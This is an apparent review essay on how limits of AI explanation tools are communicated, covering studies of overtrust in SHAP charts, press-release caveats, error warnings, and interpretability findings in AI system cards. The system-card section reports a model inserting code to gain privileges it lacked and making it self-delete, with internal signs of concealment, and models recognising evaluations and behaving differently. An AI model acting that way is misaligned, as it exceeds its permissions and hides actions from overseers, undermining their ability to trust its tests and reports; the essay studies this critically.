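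A 2024 study of remote throat examinations reports a benefit in its title, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. Its participants saw only correct advice, which the researchers list as a limitation, so an explanation that simply made people more likely to follow the advice would also have improved their accuracy.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from members of the public reading radiology reports. On some tasks where people and the AI had both been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation led people to the right answer. Perhaps people can reject a bad reason more easily when it is stated explicitly, whereas a doctor looking at a heatmap has to infer the reason.

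### Experts and their charts

Experience gives some protection against bad advice. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%, and of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions came without explanations, so the experiment measured the effect of recommendations alone.

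*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists, who might be expected to do better with SHAP charts because reading charts about models is part of their job. The researchers first watched 11 of them at a large technology company. Five used SHAP and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each variable, so its charts show the model itself and not an approximation. The researchers had built six common problems into census data on income. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age.

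Participants found only 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. Four of the 11 noticed the jump at 38. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. Only one noticed that federal employees appeared under three different names. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

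The team then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them nonsensical charts, with the variable names rearranged so that the least important variable appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely than the others to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds gave it a favourable rating for deployment. People read GAM charts more accurately than SHAP charts, though several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which develops the GAM software.

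All participants had access to a tutorial explaining the charts, but few could describe the charts correctly afterwards. Some trusted SHAP because it was popular. There was no comparison group without a tutorial, so the results can't show how much the tutorial helped. They do show that putting the necessary information in the documentation is not enough to make readers understand the charts, even when they have the training to follow it.

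In a later controlled experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those with SHAP or GAM charts spent about a fifth as much time as those who explored the data without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools took more effort and did not solve the problem.

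The researchers attribute this to people stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. They illustrate it with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. To reverse the prediction for a 37-year-old survivor, a reader might suggest raising the passenger's age to 70, because older passengers were less likely to survive. This suggestion is plausible but wrong for this passenger, because a first-class ticket changes the effect of age.

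The two studies had somewhat different findings on experience. In 2020 the more experienced data scientists were less easily misled by the nonsensical charts, but in 2024 experience with machine learning or with the tools did not protect people. Accurate answers were associated with lower confidence and more scepticism, though this came from an exploratory analysis, and making people more sceptical might not make them more accurate.

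Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, write that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble separating the causes of a model's prediction from causes in the world. The same confusion can lead medical researchers to report a feature as a risk factor because of its SHAP value.

### Caveats in press releases and news

If documentation doesn't reach the reader, a writer could put the caveat in the main text. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) describes three experiments in which people read news stories with or without sentences such as "Further research is needed to validate the results". The caveats made the researchers seem more cautious and had no effect on how interesting or understandable people found the stories, although many people assume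 that caveats reduce readers' attention. These results don't show that caveats change what readers would do.

Caveats also have to remain in place when journalists rewrite research for their readers. Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 312 health press releases (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). In some, they changed the headlines and main claims to match the strength of the evidence, so that a release about a study showing only a correlation did not claim a cause. In others, they added a statement about whether the study could show causes. Some releases received both changes.

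Press offices did not always use the wording they were assigned, which weakened the comparison. When the press release was assigned a caveat about causation, 15% of news stories carried one, compared with 10% otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. When the press release actually contained a caveat, 20% of stories carried one, and when it did not, none did.

Caution was more likely to reach the news when it was in the press release's headline. When that headline matched the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, compared with 32% when it did not. The difference was much smaller when releases were compared by the group they were assigned to, 56% against 52%. It is therefore safer to word the claim correctly than to rely on a separate sentence to correct it, because a journalist can delete that sentence and keep the claim.

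Neither change seemed to reduce coverage. The researchers said on Medical Xpress (2019) that most of their findings came from observational analyses, so press releases that kept their caveats may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

People shared messages about scientific findings less often when the messages expressed more uncertainty, both in a field study of over two million social media posts and in an experiment. For the spread of a claim, whether readers share a message matters more than whether it interests them. Fiscutean and Rosu counted words expressing scientific uncertainty in news published at the start and the declared end of the COVID-19 pandemic. Science publications kept using these words at a high rate, while general news outlets returned to their earlier level.

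Who states the limit also matters. *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, Torres Vera's summary of work by Ratcliff and Wicke, reports that people saw researchers as more objective when the researchers disclosed the uncertainty themselves, but trusted the study less when outside scientists raised it. Developers who worry that admitting a limit will damage their reputation may risk more damage by leaving critics to point it out.

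### Warnings about wrong advice

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings on AI advice. They had reason to look beyond explanations because a meta-analysis they cite by Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Participants in their experiments judged whether pictures of tissue showed signs of an invented disease, based on whether most cells were dark or light. For 60 pictures, an AI suggested an answer. It was always wrong about pictures with one particular mix of cells (40:60 in the first experiment and 60:40 in the second) and right about all the others. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without help. The table gives their error rates on pictures with the mix that the AI got wrong.

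| What people learned beforehand | With the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (175 students): nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second experiment (198 adults): no warning | 30% | 28% |
| General warning that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |

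The warnings seem to have worked without making people reject good advice. In the first experiment, error rates on the other pictures did not differ between the groups. In the second, a one-sentence general warning nearly halved the errors, and the benefit remained after the AI was removed.

Vicente and Matute also conclude that giving the error rate works better than giving the accuracy rate, even though both carry the same information. The evidence for this is weak. The averages are consistent with the conclusion, but the direct comparison between the two wordings was not significant, and the group told about errors did significantly better than the uninformed group in only one of the three blocks of pictures.

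A third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that saw no advice. People who received both the AI's bad advice and the warning still made more errors than this group, so the warning removed only part of the harm.

People can know roughly how often a tool fails and still not check it when it matters. At the end of the first experiment, the uninformed group estimated that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong. The true figure was 17%, and both informed groups' estimates were further off, yet the uninformed group had followed the bad advice most. The informed groups were therefore protected by something other than knowing the error rate.

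None of this advice came with an explanation, so these results are only indirect evidence about warnings on heatmaps or SHAP charts. The two imaging studies in which Ud Din and colleagues found a safety benefit are more direct evidence. One deliberately added friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations. Designs like these make readers do some of the checking that a caveat only recommends.

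### Which results apply to technical readers

The overtrust results carry over most easily, because Kaur's participants in both studies were technical readers with relevant training and documentation. In the first study, they also had time to explore the data themselves. Someone who downloads a sparse autoencoder and browses its labelled features does much the same work, though nobody in these studies used one.

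The benefit of a general warning is harder to generalise. In Vicente and Matute's task, people could check every recommendation by looking at the colours of the cells, and they rarely made mistakes on most other kinds of picture. The warning gave them a reason to use a skill they already had. A radiologist who reads that a heatmap may not reflect the model can inspect the X-ray again, which helps with the diagnosis, but cannot inspect the model. An engineer with access to the weights can run a randomisation test or switch a feature off, so the same warning is more useful to the engineer, provided it names the check to run.

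News experiments on reader interest are weak evidence about technical readers, who usually read a paper because they need the method. The press-release trial is more relevant, because a journalist rewriting a press release and a biologist summarising a machine-learning paper both pass on somebody else's claim in fewer words. Biologists have more time than journalists and are expected to read the original, so they may keep more of the caveats. But they may also have a stronger reason to omit them if their own result depends on the method. The trial can't show which effect is stronger, and its figure of one story in five is not a reliable estimate for scientific papers.

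## How AI companies report the limits of alignment tools

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company decided not to make it generally available. An AI company's system card describes a new model and the safety tests the company has run on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long, and about 30 of those pages cover what researchers found when they examined the model's activations, partly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Interpretability is now part of the evidence about whether a model is safe, and the people who have to weigh that evidence include executives, regulators and journalists who may never have heard of an SAE.

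### A feature called "strategic manipulation"

Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to find the features that mattered most to the output, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of this part of the card. The features have labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes how Anthropic also monitored such features during training. A program regularly sampled transcripts, flagged those in which a feature reached the top 1% of its range of activity, then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. Because there is always a top 1%, this cut-off flags transcripts even from a harmless model. The flag therefore only helps researchers choose what to read, and evidence of bad behaviour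 has to come from the transcript.

In one episode, Claude Mythos needed to edit files it had no permission to change. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports that the model inserted code into a configuration file so that the code would run with higher privileges, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. These actions were visible in the transcript. The model's stated reason for the deletion was to keep the record of file changes tidy, which Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, called "plausible". But Anthropic's tools detected internal signals associated with concealment.

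The break-in is therefore well established without any interpretability, while the claim that the model meant to hide it depends heavily on what the concealment signals mean. A label can look right and still be a poor guide, as the tests of half-random SAEs showed. To judge this one, a reader would need to know how often the same signals appear when a model deletes something for innocent reasons. Suppose that 5% of such deletions are real attempts at concealment, and that a feature is active in 90% of those and in 40% of the innocent ones. The chance that an active feature indicates concealment is then

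$$\frac{0.9\times 0.05}{0.9\times 0.05+0.4\times 0.95}\approx 11\%$$

If the feature is active in only 1% of the innocent deletions, the chance rises to 83%. The numbers are invented to illustrate why a false-alarm rate would be more useful to a regulator than a list of labels.

Anthropic stated the most serious limit on page 10 of the card, where it warned that without further progress its methods "could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic misaligned action" in much more advanced systems. That warning concerns alignment in general. Warnings about particular tools come later, in the part that starts on page 113. The summary mentions one of these, that the activation verbaliser, a tool that turns activations into sentences, may confabulate (make things up). The only heading called "Limitations" in the table of contents is on page 62, and it belongs to a 24-hour review that Anthropic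 carried out before its staff began using the model widely. The abstract doesn't mention interpretability at all.

TechRadar's article relies on a series of posts by Lindsey. It quotes Lindsey accurately, but its own paraphrases differ from the quotations:

| Lindsey | TechRadar |
|---|---|
| "On 7.6% of turns, we found signs" that the model knew it was being evaluated, mostly without mentioning it | "Hidden awareness of evaluation in 7.6% of interactions" |
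| "The spookiest examples" come from early versions | "These results" don't come from the version released to the public |
| The issues were "substantially mitigated" | There is "no reason for concern" about the released version |

A turn is a single message from the model, and an interaction can contain many of them. If every interaction had ten turns and the signs appeared independently on 7.6% of turns, the share of interactions with at least one sign would be

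$$1-0.924^{10}\approx 55\%$$

The share could be much lower if the signs were concentrated in a few long conversations. The 7.6% also includes cases where the model mentioned the test, so not all of it is "hidden".

The first change makes the finding sound more certain, and the last makes the model sound safer than Anthropic claimed. In the system card, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned models as "very low, but higher than for previous models". TechRadar gives the caveat about early versions twice in the body of the article, but not in the headline or the bullet points above the text.

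*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the policy institute the Institute for Security and Technology, stayed closer to the original. It describes the concealment finding in terms of "features related to concealment" and attributes the reckless behaviour to earlier versions of the model. But it presents the concealment finding alongside events such as the model shutting down more jobs than it had been told to. A policymaker could easily take both as the same kind of observation, although the shutdowns are something the model did and the concealment finding is an interpretation of its activations.

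### How often a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so companies have started looking for signs of recognition in the model's activations.

Anthropic wrote in the abstract of its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods. In May, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues described the same audit more confidently in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They wrote that their tool had "helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviors" and had uncovered cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated.

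The tool consists of two language models. The first turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the difference small:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big\|\mathbf{h}-R\big(V(\mathbf{h})\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $V$ is the model that writes the description and $R$ is the model that does the reconstruction. As with an SAE, good reconstruction does not show that the description is true. If $V$ wrote "the user is a nurse" whenever Claude suspected a test, and $R$ learned to decode this, the loss would be just as low. Both models start as copies of Claude, which should pull them towards the ordinary meanings of words, but the loss does not require it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues disclose in their introduction that the training "does not explicitly incentivize" interpretable or faithful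 explanations. In the abstract they call the explanations "plausible".

They also ran more demanding tests, checking their case studies with other interpretability techniques and with varied prompts. They then gave the tool to AI agents and asked them to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the data that had caused the misalignment. This is good evidence that the tool helps auditors, but it does not establish that any particular sentence about Claude's beliefs is accurate. Four days after the paper appeared, the commentator Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, agreed that the method works but complained that Anthropic's press release left out three structural problems with it.

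By November, Anthropic was publishing a score for evaluation awareness. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means the internal signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice the model made. Transcripts score lower if the model recognised the test but did nothing about it, so it may have been aware in more than 43% of cases. The figure can't be compared with April's 7.6%, which counted turns instead of transcripts and used a different definition, so the apparent sixfold increase may not be real.

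cheema credits Anthropic with making a serious effort to measure awareness, but objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $r$ be the rate of bad behaviour in the audit and $u$ the rate when awareness plays no part. If the model never misbehaves in the 43% of transcripts where awareness affects its choices, and the transcripts are otherwise alike, then

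$$r=0.57\,u\qquad\text{and so}\qquad u\approx 1.75\,r$$

On these assumptions, the audit would understate the problem by less than half. But awareness could also make the audit overstate the problem, if the model behaves recklessly because it treats the test as having no real consequences. An experiment like the one in the April card's section "Inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness" can show which way the effect goes.

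A reader also needs to know what awareness score would have changed the company's decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about the biology tests in the same card, asking what higher number would have triggered the next threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents limits more prominently. It makes numbered claims with graded wording, such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", and gives each limitation a full-sentence heading, such as "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". An executive who reads only the table of contents will still see that heading. But the heading is on page 68, and page 45 has the claim it most obviously weakens, that the alignment assessment makes unknown severe misalignment unlikely. All these documents come from Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may present their results differently.

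### "90% of neurons"

Goodfire's October 2026 essay on neurons reached the public much faster than any system card. Above the title, Cammarata calls it "an informal research essay and working hypothesis". But the title, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, has no qualifier, and the line beneath it claims that "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters", so headline writers could take a bold claim directly from the essay.

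In a long note on the essay's best-known number, Cammarata writes that a single score isn't very important, but that early reviewers "felt unanchored without even a rough number" when it was left out. Cammarata asks readers to treat the figure only as a "broad pointer".

Within a day, the 99% figure was in a headline. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech (DeepTech深科技) published *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) ("Is AI about to crack its own black box?"). That evening another Chinese outlet, Leiphone, ran Gao Yunyi's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) ("Overturning everything! Nick Cammarata's long essay declares that AI is not a black box and 99% of neurons are clearly visible"). Two English articles followed on 20 October. The International Business Times UK published one, and the site Newsroom America published the other, a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting titled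 *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| Cammarata, main text | In preliminary audits of one model, "roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job" |
| DeepTech深科技, headline | A former OpenAI researcher has found that the functions of 90% of neurons can be explained |
| 高, headline | AI is not a black box, and 99% of neurons are clearly visible |
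| International Business Times UK, description | Cammarata "now says most neurons are readable", and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes it |
| Newsroom America, headline | AI models "may be easier to understand than thought" |

DeepTech's headline omits "preliminary" and "roughly", and refers to neurons instead of poles. Each neuron has two poles, so if 90% of poles have one main job and the two are independent, only $0.9^2=81\%$ of neurons have one main job at each pole. The headline also understates how much is understood, because Cammarata estimates that only 2% to 4% of the poles are not yet understood. The 99% that Leiphone's headline applies to AI in general seems to come from the last layer of an improved image classifier, where Cammarata found 99% to 100% of the neurons easy to interpret.

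DeepTech's article is much more careful than its headline. It keeps the qualifiers "preliminary" and "about", and notes that the 90% can't be compared directly with the 1.7% that OpenAI's tools could explain in 2023, because the models, tools and standards were different. Near the end, it says that nobody has independently reproduced the results and that the evidence for superposition is still valid. This difference between headline and article is consistent with the trial of health press releases, in which news headlines tended to follow the headline of the release.

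Other researchers were more cautious. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

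Hilton's 0.01% is as hard to interpret as the 90%, because nobody has defined a unit of "inner workings". Both numbers could be right. A researcher might be able to describe nearly every neuron in a layer of 1,000 while knowing almost nothing about how those neurons, which form 499,500 pairs, work together to produce a lie or a line of code. The safety question depends mostly on how they work together.

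The claim also reached Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that he was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

### Checklists and reporting standards

Several groups have proposed rules that would make researchers routinely state such limits. The broadest proposal comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in July. They argue that the field should have decided what its methods were for before inventing them. They want researchers to say who an explanation is for and what that person should be able to do with it, to make claims that can be proved wrong,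 and to test those claims for that particular purpose. The paper includes a checklist for authors.

Under these rules, "the model showed signs of concealment" would need to become a claim that a test could refute, such as "This feature is active more often when the model hides an action from its user than when it deletes files for ordinary reasons." Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods presented as useful to somebody, and exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. A company that uses SAE features to support a judgement about a model's safety can't reasonably claim that exemption.

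To show the need for the checklist, the researchers had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 conference papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, 11% included a formal definition of what the explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. They also surveyed 34 people who use or study these methods. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

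The other July checklist, by Sarpong and Commey, is narrower and easier to apply. Its ten items concern the choices that determine the result of methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. For SHAP, the main choice is what it means for a variable to be absent. For Integrated Gradients, it is which image or record to compare the input with, and along which path. For LIME, it is how far the altered cases may differ from the original. In the loan example, the missed payment was either the main reason for the refusal or no reason at all, and one sentence about the reference group would have let the applicant see why. The checklist leaves out mechanistic interpretability, so it doesn't cover SAE features, although it is also fair to ask what comparison underlies the gradients Anthropic used to choose which features mattered.

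Medicine has had reporting standards for longer. TRIPOD+AI lists what a paper on a medical prediction model should report, including where the data came from, how accurate the model is, whether its predicted risks match the actual rates, and what its limitations are. PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge whether a study's methods could have biased its results. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, note that neither standard concentrates on how researchers produce and check explanations. They propose three additions:

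- *A checkpoint.* Researchers confirm that the explanations make clinical sense, and reconsider the model if implausible variables dominate without a good reason.
- *A stability test.* Researchers repeat the SHAP analysis on, for example, 1,000 resampled versions of the data, and the model fails if the most important variables keep changing places.
- *A causal check.* Researchers compare the important variables with established medical knowledge, ideally using a diagram of causes and effects.

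These would catch some bad models, but none of them tests faithfulness. The checkpoint and the causal check test whether experts find an explanation plausible. An explanation can also be stable and wrong, like an edge detector's outline, which is the same on every run. Zhang and colleagues warn, as many medical papers do not, that SHAP values are not evidence of causes. But they also write that two items of TRIPOD+AI "require transparent explanation and fairness evaluation", although elsewhere in the article they describe one of those items as covering accuracy, calibration and clinical usefulness. A reader could conclude that the standard requires SHAP.

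There is little evidence that these reporting standards change what researchers write. The two July checklists are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. A review of kidney-disease models by Suleiman's group found that only 12 of 169 studies had checked whether predicted risks matched actual rates, as TRIPOD+AI recommends. Some of those studies may be older than the standard, so the figure doesn't show whether the standard works. Journals might get better results by refusing to review papers without a completed checklist than by merely recommending one.

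### Whether warnings lead people to abandon useful tools

An objection to all these proposals is that a long list of limits may persuade people to give up on tools that work. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly. People who had found the methods useful may have been more willing to take part, and data scientists can be enthusiastic about charts they misread, as the researchers acknowledge. Even so, an imperfect heatmap can help an engineer find a real bug. Safety teams could lose useful tools if executives heard only that SAEs had failed. Anthropic's internal tools gave it more reason to question the model's tidy explanation for the self-deleting code.

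Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss the view, held by some researchers, that many current methods are so misleading that discarding them is more practical than building a theory around them. They reply that work on foundations would give future methods clear goals and tests, as well as proving theorems about existing ones. They also reject the idea that good practice will emerge by itself in explainability, as it did in deep learning. Deep learning researchers could track their progress by rising accuracy, but explainability researchers have no such signal.

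Experiments give some reason to think that warnings can reduce errors without making people reject good advice, as they did in Vicente and Matute's study. Executives reading a system card can't check it as easily, though, and may react differently. The effect probably depends heavily on how specific the warning is. A safety team can't work out what to do next from "SAEs are unreliable." If the warning is "A flagged transcript is worth reading, but an unflagged one may still contain deception," the team can keep using the tool, and executives will know that an absence of flags doesn't prove the model is safe.
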